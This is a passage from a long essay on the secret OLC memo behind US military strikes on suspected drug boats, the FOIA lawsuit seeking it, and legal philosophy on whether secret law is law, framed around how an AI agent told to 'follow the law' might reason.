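Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, which the government says are smuggling drugs. Officials defend the strikes by citing a classified OLC memo that they refuse to publish. Anyone judging the strikes today has roughly the same information as an AI agent would if an officer ordered it to help with them and it could not read the memo.

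Such an agent could still form a public law reading, the best judgment anyone can make about what the law requires using only published sources. The value of that reading depends on how much of the government's case rests on published law and how much rests on facts that only the government has.

### What is public

*Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over the memo, gives the main dates. On July 25, 2025, President Trump authorised military force against "foreign criminal groups" that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On August 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered strikes on suspected smuggling boats, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board first. The strikes began on September 2, and OLC issued its memo on September 5.

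Nobody could have read the memo on the day of the first strike, because OLC had not yet issued it. The government's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Clayton and Aronoff, 2026) states that OLC had given the advice weeks earlier, had discussed it with senior lawyers from the White House, the National Security Council and three agencies, and later recorded it in the memo. On this account, an official who claimed legal approval on September 2 would have been telling the truth, but could have cited only conversations as evidence.

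The death toll is public, although the counts differ slightly. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026), written for the ACLU and the other groups suing for the memo, reports at least 185 dead in 54 strikes by late April 2026. *U.S. Judge Demands Identification of Those with Access to Military Strike Justification* (Ramirez, 2026) reports at least 238 dead in 79 operations by late October, citing InSight Crime, a group that studies organised crime in the Americas. Ramirez also cites a count of only three known survivors in the first year.

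Officials announce the strikes on social media, where they post short edited videos and assert that terrorist organisations were operating the boats. They have told Congress that the United States is in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels, meaning a war with an armed group rather than another state, but Congress has not authorised such a war.

### What people have reported about the memo

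The government's court filings confirm that White House lawyers who advise the National Security Council asked for the document, and that a deputy assistant attorney general at OLC wrote and signed it. They also confirm that a statement of facts is attached, and that OLC addressed both whether the president could order military action and how the executive branch should carry it out.

The filings do not describe the memo's reasoning. The public knows about it from members of Congress who have seen the memo and from journalists' unnamed sources. Stein and colleagues collected many of these accounts. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said the memo runs 48 or 49 pages and rests on the idea of an armed conflict with the cartels. Such a conflict, he said, requires violence too serious for the police to handle and an enemy with a military-like hierarchy and aims.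 CNN reported that OLC's reasoning covers a secret and expansive list of cartels and suspected traffickers. *The Washington Post* reported a conclusion that people who take part in the strikes would not be exposed to prosecution.

Officials familiar with the memo told The Intercept (2025) that OLC considers the drugs a lawful target because selling them brings in revenue. Press accounts also mention an argument that the United States is defending its allies in the region. According to Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the memo cites fentanyl's potential as a chemical weapon, and a Justice Department spokesperson replied that the opinion does not rely on that argument. The report and the reply could both be right, since lawyers often include arguments that their conclusion does not need. Refuting the fentanyl argument therefore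 might not undermine the opinion.

Readers of the memo disagree about its quality. Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told the Senate it misquotes documents from the founding era and rests on a theory of presidential war powers that contradicts the Constitution. Another senator, quoted in the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, called it "broad enough to authorize just about anything". But Charles Young, a former senior Pentagon lawyer, testified that lawyers from the CIA, the State Department, the Pentagon and elsewhere had worked on the question together, and the *Post* reported that they were unanimous. Their unanimity would be better evidence if outsiders knew who was in the group and what facts it was given. Kaine's criticism is more specific, but outsiders can't check his claim about misquotation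 without the text.

### Two different justifications

Trump's public argument is about overdoses. He said on *60 Minutes* that each boat "kills 25,000" Americans. *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the military had sunk 21 boats after about two months. At 25,000 lives a boat, that would be 525,000 lives saved. Drug overdoses of every kind killed about 80,000 people in the United States in all of 2024, so Trump's figure can't be right.

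The reasoning that The Intercept describes does not depend on the figure. If the boats are targets because drug sales pay for a cartel's war, the number of overdoses is irrelevant, and a boat taking cocaine to Europe is as valid a target as one taking it to Florida. But this theory requires an actual war, because there are no military targets outside one. An agent that judged the strikes by the president's public statements would have found a real error, but in an argument that OLC may never have made.

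### The case from published law

Marty Lederman, a law professor who used to work at OLC, argues that the strikes have no basis in the president's constitutional powers. According to Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield*, he also thinks they violate the ban on assassination and the prohibitions on murder in federal and military law.

The assassination ban is the least secure of these grounds for someone outside the government. It comes from an executive order, and under the OLC opinion that Senator Whitehouse disclosed in 2007, a president can depart from such an order without telling anyone. The murder statutes are more secure because only Congress can change them. However, they forbid *unlawful* killing, and a soldier who kills an enemy fighter in a war is not a murderer. OLC relied on that principle in its 2010 memo on killing an American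 citizen by drone. Whether killing the people on the boats is murder therefore depends on whether there is a war and whether they are legitimate targets in it.

Stein and colleagues answer no to both questions. The law of war recognises this kind of conflict only where an organised armed group is engaged in protracted armed violence. They argue that drug trafficking is a crime rather than armed violence and that cartels are not such groups. They add that even in a war, soldiers may not attack civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting, and they cite the Pentagon's own law of war manual for that rule.

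The administration replies that an armed conflict exists, that the strikes comply with the law governing it, and that the president does not need Congress's approval. Officials refer people to the memo for the reasons.

Secret facts could help the administration much more with some of these steps than with others. On whether a war exists, intelligence might show that a cartel is better organised than it looks from outside. Secret evidence of protracted fighting against the United States is much harder to imagine, because people would have witnessed the fighting. If OLC instead counts drug deaths as armed violence, it is making a legal argument, which people can assess without a security clearance. They can also assess arguments about the president's power to act without Congress, which lawyers have debated in public for two centuries.

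Whether a particular boat was linked to a particular cartel is harder for outsiders to judge, because the public does not know which groups are on the list, what most of the boats were carrying, or how the military determined who was aboard. An AI agent that helped choose targets might see more of this evidence than any outside critic, even if it never saw the memo, and it might also see that the evidence was thin.

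The revenue theory rests on the factual claim that drug money pays for weapons and the legal claim that this makes the cargo a military target. On the legal question, the United States has long taken a broader view than many other governments, for instance when it bombed the Islamic State's oil trucks. But the theory, as reported, covers only the cargo. The crew would still be civilians unless OLC has a separate argument about them, and the military would have to justify their deaths as incidental harm that was not excessive compared with the value of sinking the drugs. No published account explains how OLC addresses this problem.

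One attack can be judged with almost none of this information. The Washington Times (2025) reported that administration officials had confirmed that American forces struck a boat a second time in early September 2025 to kill survivors of the first strike. The Pentagon's manual cites an order to fire on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. That rule applies in wartime, so a secret finding that the country is at war would not make such an order lawful. The White House answered that the commander had acted lawfully to make sure the boat was destroyed. The dispute is therefore about what the forces were aiming at, and the memo, written three days after the attack to record earlier advice, is unlikely to resolve it.

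Publicly available law therefore supports firmer conclusions about some parts of the campaign than others. It gives strong grounds for thinking that deliberately killing survivors is unlawful, and good grounds for doubting that there is a war at all, but it does little to show whether a given boat belonged to a cartel.

### What the Maduro memo adds

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Ten days later the U.S. government published a redacted version of OLC's December memo about the operation. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, points out that in earlier opinions of this kind OLC had decided whether the operation was constitutional, but this time it laid out the arguments and left the U.S. president to determine both the facts and the law.

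The boat memo may have a similar weakness. Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memo justifying Trump's lethal boat strikes* cites a *New York Times* report that OLC relied on Trump's own statements to justify the strikes. If so, a reader of the memo would learn which facts the lawyers had assumed but would still have to find out elsewhere whether they were true. This is a guess based on a second-hand report and a memo about a different operation, which OLC treated as military support for law enforcement.

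The release also bears on the government's reason for secrecy. Clayton and Aronoff write that the legal analysis in the boat memo depends on classified information, including intelligence sources and methods. Stein and colleagues argue that the government could release the legal analysis, citing the Venezuela memo and a published OLC opinion on the 2018 air strikes in Syria. Those examples show that OLC can sometimes separate legal analysis from classified information, even for a military operation, but only someone who has read the boat memo can know whether that is possible here.

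### When legal advice becomes working law

The lawsuit over the boat memo depends largely on the working-law doctrine. An agency can't withhold legal reasoning as advice once it has adopted that reasoning as its own law, because the public has a right to know the rules the agency applies.

The Supreme Court made this distinction in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), a case about memos by lawyers at the federal labour board. The board had to release memos explaining why its general counsel would not file a complaint, because those memos ended the matter. It could withhold memos explaining why the general counsel would file one, because the case still had to be argued and decided.

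OLC opinions are hard to fit into this scheme because another agency decides what to do with them. Two appeals courts reached different outcomes in 2014. In the FBI case described earlier, the court in Washington let the government withhold a 2010 OLC opinion on how the bureau could obtain telephone records.

The other case concerned OLC's memo on the drone killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist who died in Yemen in 2011. The Second Circuit ordered the government to release much of the memo. It held that the government had waived its right to secrecy, because officials had repeatedly assured the public that such killings were lawful and the Justice Department had released a paper containing much of the same reasoning. The judges did not base the order on working law. The following year the same court followed the FBI ruling on working law and refused to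 order the release of other OLC documents.

Under these cases, the government can more easily keep a legal opinion private if its officials do not publicly cite it as the legal basis for their actions. In the boat campaign, officials have cited the memo many times.

### Judge Engelmayer's order

The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights requested the memo in October 2025 and sued that December. The government cited three exemptions, two protecting classified information and intelligence sources and a third covering privileged documents. Kalmbacher (2026), in *Judge rubbishes 'secret law' and rejects Trump admin excuses*, reports that the parties moved closer on the first two, enough in theory to permit a redacted release. The dispute then centred on privilege, which could justify withholding every page.

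The Justice Department (2026) argued in May that the memo was not working law, because OLC had advised the president and had no authority to decide for him. In July the Justice Department (2026) added that legal advice is only one of many inputs into a decision about military action. It also noted that General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and other officials had discussed the memo only because senators asked them about it.

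On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, rejected the government's working-law argument. He found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as "its effective law and policy" on the strikes (quoted in Klasfeld, 2026, *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo*). An agency may not apply secret law and protect it by calling it advice. The finding defeated two of the government's privilege claims, those covering deliberations and lawyer-client communications.

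It did not defeat the presidential communications privilege, which protects what the president and close advisers tell each other while making decisions. Engelmayer held that this privilege covered the memo when OLC wrote it and might still cover it. A court can thus find that a document is the law an agency is actually applying and still let the government keep all of it secret. For an AI agent, the lack of a published rule is therefore no sign that the rule doesn't exist or that a court would object to hiding it.

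The government can lose this privilege by circulating a document beyond the president's circle for purposes other than advising him, so Engelmayer asked who had read this one. Earl Matthews, the Pentagon's general counsel, had sworn that only cleared senior officials, military leaders and their lawyers with a "need to know" had access to the Pentagon's copy. That did not satisfy the judge. ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) quotes his observation that needing to know the limits of his authority does not make a commander a presidential adviser.

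Engelmayer did not assume that commanders had read the memo. Caine had testified that they rigorously follow its guidance, but Engelmayer pointed out that they could do this without seeing it if someone had told them its conclusions. The people carrying out the strikes may therefore be in much the same position as an AI agent that has heard only that the lawyers approve.

The rule also gives the government a reason to keep the memo from the people who carry out strikes. The more of them who read it for that purpose, the weaker the government's claim to the privilege becomes. A commander who read the memo to check its reasoning before giving an order could make publication more likely.

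### Where the case stands

Engelmayer gave the government 14 days to hand over the memo for him to read in private, together with a sworn list of everyone who had seen it, when, and why. On October 8 the government asked him to reconsider the order for the list, in a 15-page motion described in *'Misapprehension of the law'* (Kalmbacher, 2026). According to Engelmayer's later ruling, the government mainly argued that it could not lose the privilege by sharing the memo inside the executive branch, and that making it give a judge the list would violate the separation of powers.

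He rejected both on October 27 and called them baseless. He had already said that the government could show the list only to him, not to the ACLU or the public. He wrote that the list would give the government a "straightforward path to victory" if its statements about limited access were true. The government's reluctance might suggest that many people have read the memo, but it might equally reflect a general objection to judges examining how the White House handles its advice.

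By then the government had given him the memo. On November 10 it filed another declaration and brief. Kalmbacher (2026) reported in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses* that the ACLU responded on November 20, arguing that the new submissions only confirmed that the presidential privilege does not apply. No ruling on release had followed by late November, almost fifteen months after OLC issued the memo.

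If the ACLU wins, the public will probably get a redacted text, with the legal argument visible and many of the facts blacked out. Outsiders could then test Kaine's complaint about misquotation and see how OLC's argument deals with the crews, but they would not learn who was on the boats. The ruling would not decide whether the strikes are lawful, because the only question before Engelmayer is whether the government may keep the memo secret. Relatives of two men killed in one strike brought a wrongful-death suit in Massachusetts in January 2026, so a different court may consider the killings themselves.

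## Can a rule that is kept secret count as law?

Judge Engelmayer found that the Pentagon treated the boat memo as its effective law, but he left open whether the government may keep all of it secret. Some legal philosophers would call a secret law a contradiction, because they think a rule has to be public to be law. Others think secrecy makes a law worse but doesn't stop it from being law. This disagreement affects whether an AI agent told to "follow the law" has to follow a hidden memo.

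If a government secretly makes it a crime to send money to certain charities, then prosecutes a woman who gave to one of them, it punishes her for breaking a rule she needed to know in order to obey. A secret memo might instead tell intelligence officers that they may compile files on citizens without a court order, which is roughly what the officer with the two hundred names claimed. The memo gives those citizens no rule to obey, so the argument that people must know a rule to obey it doesn't apply to them.

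### Fuller's king and his secret code

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, told the story of King Rex, who sets out to reform his country's laws and fails in eight ways. One of his failures is to write a code and keep it secret. According to INFLIBNET's summary, *Lon L. Fuller*, Rex's subjects resent this because they want to know in advance what is illegal so that they can avoid it. Fuller drew eight requirements from the king's failures and called them the inner morality of law. In his view, a ruler who fails completely at any one of them, for instance by never publishing a rule, has made no legal system at all, rather than a bad one.

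Goitein takes Fuller to mean that a secret law is not law. That is a fair reading of Fuller's general argument, but his claim about complete failure concerns whole legal systems, and he allowed exceptions for single rules. In a passage quoted in Benjamin's *The Many Faces of Secrecy* (2017), Fuller accepted that a legislature might have to hide the details of a law that funds research on a new weapon. But he could imagine no emergency that would justify hiding a law that creates a new crime or changes what makes a will valid. So he would reject the secret law on charities outright, while the memo to intelligence officers might seem closer to the weapons law.

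Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, discussed a report that a secret enactment had made the killings in Nazi concentration camps "lawful", and asked whether anyone would seriously want postwar courts to search Hitler's files for such laws. He pointed out that a government doesn't need secret statutes, because it can leave a published statute in place and privately instruct officials to give it an outrageous interpretation. If it is willing to do that, the meaning of every law is in a sense secret. The crimes Fuller discussed were on another scale, but the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) used the same mechanism in 2002, when the torture statute stayed in print and a memorandum interpreted it so narrowly that it lost most of its content.

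Fuller had reasons for publishing laws besides warning people. He knew that hardly anyone reads statutes, but thought publication justified if even one person in a hundred did, because that person could criticise a law and notice when officials disregarded it. Another of his eight requirements is that officials follow the rules they have announced. A secret permission that contradicts a statute violates this requirement, even if it is addressed only to officials, but one that settles a detail the statute left open does not.

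### Hart: a secret law can be valid and bad

H.L.A. Hart, the Oxford philosopher whom Fuller was answering in 1958, thought every legal system has a "rule of recognition", a test its officials share for deciding what counts as law. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022) gives the example of a rule that a bill is law if majorities in Congress pass it and the president signs it. This test does not require publication. Officials could add that requirement, and an unpublished bill would then not be law in that country, but nothing in the nature of law obliges them to. According to Pomona College's *Fuller on Hart and Nazi law*, Hart would reply to the story of Rex that the king's laws are stupid, and that one can say so without making morality part of the definition of law.

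On this view, the donor may have broken a real law if the country's officials accept secret decrees. Hart did not think this settled how anyone should treat her. He wanted people to be able to say that something is the law but too wicked to obey.

Jeremy Bentham, the English reformer, had already combined the two positions. Hart (1958) credits him with the demand that governments publish their laws and make them widely known before enforcing them. Bentham compared the judge-made law of his day to training a dog by waiting until it does something its owner dislikes and then beating it. He thought this was a scandalous way to make law, but he did not conclude that the result was not law.

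Hart's account still requires somebody to know the rules. Dakota Rudesill, quoted in *On Secret Law* (2016), argues that Hart and Fuller both treat law as a set of rules that create obligations, and that a government must share such rules with the people subject to them and with the officials who administer and oversee them. Hart himself required less than this, since officials must share a test of validity but need not all know every rule that passes it. For example, the NSA's lawyers could accept that OLC opinions were binding without having read the one Yoo wrote about their own programme.

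Hart's test is hard to apply to the secret memo because American officials only partly agree on what an OLC opinion is. The executive branch treats it as binding but the courts do not, and everyone ranks the statute above the opinion that interprets it. The test therefore supports calling the memo a valid internal rule of the executive branch, but not calling it the law of the United States.

### Where the argument from notice runs out

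The most familiar objection to secret law is that people can't follow a rule they don't know, so it is unfair to punish them for breaking it. This objection is decisive in the donor's case. It does not apply to the memo, which requires nothing of anyone outside the government, and defenders of secrecy rely on that difference.

Some real cases fall between the two examples. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) describes the rules for American terrorist watch lists, which were addressed to officials and remained secret until journalists obtained them in 2014. An FBI agent misunderstood a form and put a Stanford graduate student on the No-Fly List. The government resisted her lawsuit for years, and the mistake came to light only at trial, eight years after she sued. Knowing the rules in advance would not have kept her off the list, because nothing she did had put her there. She needed to know the rules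 to show that the government had broken them.

This replacement for notice also covers the secret memo. People who know the rules on surveillance files can complain to a court or a member of Congress that an agency has exceeded them, but if the rules are secret, they can't tell an abuse from an authorised operation. The replacement is limited, because someone who never learns that a file on her exists can't contest it, however clear the published rule is.

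Immanuel Kant offered a different test in 1795, arguing that an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as hypothetical publicity. The test depends on what would happen if the government announced its policy, so a government could pass it without announcing anything.

The result of Kant's test depends on how specifically one describes the policy. Announcing "we are tapping this man's phone" would ruin the tap, but that is a weak objection to it. The United States has announced by statute the more general rule that police may tap phones when a judge finds certain conditions met. A rule that officers may compile files on citizens without a court order could also be announced without warning anybody in particular. But that rule fails the test if officials would have to abandon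 it once it was announced because Congress and the public would not accept it. The bulk collection of telephone records may well have failed, since Congress ended it two years after a newspaper revealed it.

Kant conceded that a policy can pass his publicity test and still be unjust, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his intentions. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, rejected the test. He thought it could be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to recommend openly. Manes lists a modern version of this view among the reasons for secret law, which is that secrecy protects a valuable programme from misguided public opinion. This is the hardest defence to reconcile with democracy, because it treats the public's likely objection as the reason for not telling them.

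### What Kutz adds

In *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity*, Christopher Kutz, a Berkeley law professor whom Goitein quotes at length, argues that secret law would be wrong even if it took no one by surprise. He sees law as one way a society settles what it stands for. People need to know their country's laws to see themselves as agreeing with it or dissenting from it, so secret law, he writes, "severs me from membership in my state".

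Kutz's main example is torture. Most citizens will never interrogate a prisoner or face interrogation, so a rule about interrogation will never guide their conduct. They still have a stake in whether their country tortures people, and Kutz thinks this stake does not depend on whether they voted on the matter. His objection therefore covers secret permissions as fully as secret criminal prohibitions. It is most persuasive for permissions with obvious moral weight. A secret rule on whether to keep intercepted data for four years or five does not seem to cut anyone off from their country.

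Kutz also counts "low-salience" rules, which are technically public but which hardly anyone notices, as a kind of secret law. Nelson (2019), in *Secret Law Revisited*, argues that obscurity is different from secrecy and does not explain what was wrong in the case Kutz had in mind. The distinction matters more for an AI agent than for most people, because an agent can find an obscure clause on page 900 of a spending bill in seconds but cannot read classified material without permission.

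### Publicity as a condition of legality in Europe

European human rights law makes publicity part of the legal test. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and correspondence, and a state may interfere with them only "in accordance with the law". The European Court of Human Rights interprets this phrase as requiring a rule of domestic law that is accessible to the people it affects and precise enough for them to foresee its consequences.

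The court applied this to secret surveillance in *Malone v United Kingdom* (1984). James Malone, an antique dealer on trial for handling stolen goods, learned in court that the police had tapped his telephone. An English judge had held that the tapping was lawful because no law forbade it. The Strasbourg court found a violation because English law did not say with reasonable clarity when and how the authorities could tap telephones.

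The judges had to address the problem that a suspect who can foresee a wiretap will stop using the phone. They answered that foreseeability requires the law to tell people adequately in what circumstances and on what conditions officials may listen, but does not entitle anyone to know when the police are likely to be listening. The requirement is meant to prevent officials from arbitrarily using a power they exercise in secret, so it applies to secret permissions even though the argument from notice does not.

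*Liberty v United Kingdom* (2008) concerned the bulk interception of telephone, fax and email traffic in the 1990s, including traffic between Britain and Ireland. A British statute told ministers to make "arrangements" limiting which intercepted messages officials could examine and keep. Ministers made these arrangements but did not publish them. The court found a violation because the public had no indication of how officials chose, shared, stored and destroyed the material. The government had argued that publication would weaken the system. The judges noted that the government had since published a code of practice on much the same subject, which suggested that a state could disclose some of these rules without endangering national security.

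The clearest example comes from the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British body that hears complaints against the intelligence services. After the Snowden leaks, Liberty, Privacy International and other groups challenged how GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, received communications that the NSA had intercepted. GCHQ had internal safeguards, which the tribunal examined in closed session. During the case the government agreed to disclose a short description of them. In December 2014 the tribunal held that the arrangements were lawful now that this description was public. In February 2015 it ruled that they had been unlawful until the disclosure. This was the tribunal's first ruling against the intelligence services since it was created in 2000.

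The safeguards had not changed between those two periods. An official who followed them carefully in 2013 was still taking part in an unlawful practice, because the public had not been told they existed. Critics can fairly say that the remedy was slight, since a few published paragraphs were enough to make the sharing lawful. The European requirement applies to the rules on interfering with people's rights, not to every legal opinion about those rules. British ministers by convention do not disclose the advice of the government's law officers, so an AI agent in London could also face an opinion it isn't allowed to read.

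### The American contrast

American law treats the two examples differently. As Manes explains, the constitutional guarantee of due process forbids the government to prosecute anyone for violating a secret law, which protects the donor. Outside criminal law the protection is weaker. An agency can fine a company under its own unpublished reading of a regulation if it has privately warned the company. A federal appeals court ruled in 2006 on a secret rule about showing identification at airports. It held that a traveller had received adequate notice when airline staff told him what the rule required, though nobody would let him read it.

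Due process offers very little protection against secret rules that only give the government permission to act. For example, the rules on what the NSA may do with Americans' intercepted messages impose no duty on the public and probably affect no liberty or property interest that the due process clause protects. A federal court let the government withhold these rules in 2012, and *The Guardian* published them the next year. In Europe, secrecy about similar rules had already been enough to make the surveillance itself unlawful.

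Civil-liberties groups, with Manes among their lawyers, challenged the US government's plan to kill an American citizen in Yemen, arguing in part that the government had to disclose its standards for such killings. The government answered that disclosure would harm national security, and that anyone with an operational role in a terrorist organisation would already know he could be killed. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the government had to disclose its standards.

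Congress has legislated against hidden rules, but mostly to fix disorganization rather than deliberate secrecy. By the early 1930s federal agencies were issuing rules so haphazardly that government lawyers took a criminal case to the Supreme Court before discovering that the regulation at issue had been changed or withdrawn. The Federal Register Act of 1935 created a central place to publish rules, but it unequivocally requires publication only of orders that prescribe a penalty. The president largely decides which other orders have the general effect that requires publication, and can avoid the requirement by calling an order a directive.

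### The case for secrecy

Some rules stop working once everyone knows them. If the tax authority published exactly how it chooses which returns to audit, cheats would file returns that avoided its criteria. Bentham insisted that legislatures work in public, but thought they should suspend publicity where it would help an enemy's plans. Surveillance agencies similarly argue that publishing their rules would help their targets.

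Manes accepts the concern but thinks it justifies much less secrecy than governments claim. Criminals could exploit a police department's policy on the use of force, yet nearly every department publishes one. Goitein notes that after newspapers exposed the warrantless wiretapping programme, the Bush administration asked Congress to authorise it in a public statute rather than abandoning it as useless, and officials went on praising its effectiveness. This is good evidence that a programme can survive the publication of its general rules. It doesn't prove that publication did no harm, because outsiders don't know which targets changed their habits.

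A second worry is that lawyers will stop giving candid advice, or that officials will stop asking for it in writing. Some officials told Goitein's researchers that OLC was issuing fewer formal opinions partly because of requests under the Freedom of Information Act. She replies that agencies want written opinions to protect their staff from liability, and that advice given by phone should not count as authoritative unless somebody writes it down. Her reply is more convincing for dangerous operations, where officials badly want protection, than for routine ones. Candour is also a better reason to protect drafts and rejected options than to protect the rule an agency adopts.

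Governments also say they can't separate the legal analysis from the operation. The Second Circuit has accepted that the mere existence of legal advice about a planned operation could sometimes reveal the plan. In such cases, Goitein would publish a vague summary at once and the full interpretation when the operation is over. She thinks lawyers can usually separate the legal analysis from the operational details, and cites the FISC, which began writing some opinions for publication after 2013. Even when the government released Judge Bates's 2011 ruling on Section 702, which the court had issued in secret, it was able to black out the targets and leave the limits on surveillance legible.

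Senator Russ Feingold wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *Government in secret* that a 2003 Office of Legal Counsel memorandum on torture had stayed classified for years although it contained nothing that could harm national security. A former head of classification policy told Feingold's 2008 hearing that classifying it showed "either profound ignorance of or deep contempt for" the standards for classification.

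The remaining defence of secret law is strongest for very specific rules. Manes suggests judging a secret law partly by its "granularity", or how detailed the hidden part is. A list of the groups that the military may attack could reveal intelligence about them. But an enemy would learn very little from the theory that drug revenue turns a cargo into a military target, so the government would need another reason to hide it.

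### What "follow the law" would mean on each view

An agent built on Fuller's view would treat the published statute as the law and the officer's memo as a possible departure from it. If the order to compile two hundred files contradicted the statute, the agent could refuse without having read the memo. But it could not reject a rule just because it was unpublished, since Fuller allowed some unpublished rules.

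On Hart's view, the agent could not dismiss the memo for being secret. It would have to find out whether the memo existed, who wrote it, and what standing officials give to documents from that office. A memo by a single agency's lawyer would not have the same standing as an OLC opinion. Even if the memo were valid, the agent would still have to decide whether to obey it, and the instruction to follow the law would not help it decide. Bentham's motto for citizens was to obey punctually and censure freely, but an agent working with classified material may complain to only a few people.

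Kant's test is practical in that the agent could apply it without seeing the document, by asking whether the government could announce a general rule permitting such files. But the test is a moral one. An agent that refused orders because they failed it would be following ethics as well as law, and O'Keefe and colleagues chose law partly to avoid disputes about ethics. Kutz explains what citizens lose when their government hides its rules. This gives the agent even less guidance, because citizens suffer that loss whether or not the agent complies with a hidden rule.

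The European requirement is the easiest of these for an agent to apply. The agent would look for a published rule that authorises the files and sets out how officials may use them. If there were none, the order would be unlawful regardless of the memo. An agent in Washington can't conclude that the order is unlawful just because no such rule has been published. If its developer has told it only to follow the law, it still has to choose between refusing the officer, as Fuller's view suggests, and asking who wrote the memo, as Hart's suggests.

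## Does relying on a secret opinion make an action lawful?

Suppose OLC did write the memorandum about the two hundred files. The officer may think this makes the order lawful. He could mean that the opinion has changed the law, that it has settled what the executive branch takes the law to be, or that nobody who acts on it will go to prison.

The government treated these claims separately on a single day in April 2009. When the Department of Justice released four of the CIA interrogation opinions, it announced that OLC had withdrawn them, so they no longer stated the executive's position. In the same press release, Attorney General Eric Holder promised not to prosecute officials who had reasonably relied on the opinions in good faith, even though they had been withdrawn. The government would also provide those officials with free lawyers and, where federal law allowed, pay any judgment against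 them. The torture statute's definition of torture had stayed the same throughout.

### What courts and officials owe to an opinion

Courts do not have to follow opinions from the attorney general or OLC. *Are Even Torturers Immune from Suit?* (Pines, 2008), a study by a CIA lawyer, found that every court to consider the question had agreed. In 1904 a senator indicted for holding a government contract while in office cited a nearly century-old attorney general's opinion that found nothing illegal in a similar arrangement. The judge said such opinions deserved "respectful consideration" but declined to follow this one. In 1950 the Supreme Court rejected an opinion that Robert Jackson had written as attorney general. Jackson, by then a justice, voted with the majority and called his own opinion as "foggy" as the statute it interpreted.

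Officials have much less freedom than judges to reject the attorney general's legal opinions. In *Smith v. Jackson* (1918), the auditor of the Panama Canal Zone had deducted rent from a judge's salary after the attorney general concluded that the auditor had no power to do so. The Supreme Court said the auditor should have followed the attorney general's ruling despite his doubts.

The auditor, though, did something the attorney general had said he could not do. An official who declines to do something an opinion permits is not disobeying it, because the opinion does not order anyone to act. Pines thinks refusing could still be a dereliction of duty, since agencies request opinions about activities they are ready to begin, but that duty would come from a superior's order.

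A recent public opinion shows how far the executive's position and the law might diverge. On August 14, 2026, OLC released a memorandum on the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally restricts the use of the military for law enforcement. Beck (2026), in *Justice Department Releases Opinion on Military Arrests Near Borders*, reports that OLC contends the act lets soldiers make arrests in the "immediate vicinity" of military zones on the Mexican border. Mirasola (2026), in *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act*, argues that this reading has no basis in the statute or the case law. If he is right, soldiers who make such arrests will violate the act while following an opinion that the executive branch treats as binding.

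The executive's position can also be hard to identify. Garrison (2013), in *The Opinions by the Attorney General and the Office of Legal Counsel*, describes the opinions as historically "quasi-judicial". Renan (2017), in *The Law Presidents Make*, thinks that description fits only a brief period, and that lawyers, policymakers and political leaders now work out legal positions together, often informally.

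### When no court rules

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), David Barron's guidance to his lawyers, acknowledges that courts are unlikely to resolve many of the questions OLC answers. On those questions, OLC's advice "may effectively be the final word on the controlling law". Barron gave this as a reason for his lawyers to be careful. It also makes the officer's claim tempting, because if no judge will ever disagree with OLC, the difference between its opinion and the law can seem to have no practical importance.

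Two doctrines stop courts from deciding many of these cases. One is standing, which requires people who sue to show that the conduct they challenge has harmed them or is about to. The targets of a secret programme usually can't show this. The Detroit case against warrantless wiretapping failed on appeal for that reason. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to surveillance under Section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government would intercept their messages.

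The other is the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would harm national security. Judges scrutinise such claims only lightly, and if a case cannot continue without the evidence, they dismiss it. Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen who said he had been abused in CIA detention, lost his lawsuit this way in 2007.

A classified opinion can help an official in both civil and criminal court. Pines reasons that in a civil suit the government would invoke the state secrets privilege, and the judge would probably dismiss the claim because the official could not present his best defence. In a prosecution, the official would have a right to use the opinion. If the government refused to allow that, the judge would probably dismiss the charges.

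No judge in these cases finds that the official acted lawfully. An agent that concluded an action was legal because no court would stop it would be reasoning like an AI henchman.

### How the golden shield works

John Rizzo, a former general counsel of the CIA, called OLC's approval a "golden shield". He considered the interrogation opinions the executive branch's equivalent of a Supreme Court ruling and thought they would protect the agency's people "forevermore". Jack Goldsmith, who had withdrawn the torture memorandum as head of OLC, explained in Executive Functions in 2025 why this protection is so strong.

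The argument that relying on a secret opinion makes an action lawful begins with the authority of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) to settle legal questions for the executive branch. An official who has OLC's approval got it from the office entitled to give it.

The next layer is a rule of constitutional due process with the odd name "entrapment by estoppel". The government may not assure someone that an act is legal and then punish him for it, as long as he relied on the assurance reasonably. Wendel, in *Golden Shields*, sets out the test used by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The defendant has to prove that

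- an official with authority to give the advice gave it;
- that official knew all the relevant facts;
- the official told the defendant that the conduct was permissible;
- the defendant relied on the advice; and
- his reliance was reasonable.

Ordinarily, a mistake about the law is no defence, so this is a considerable concession.

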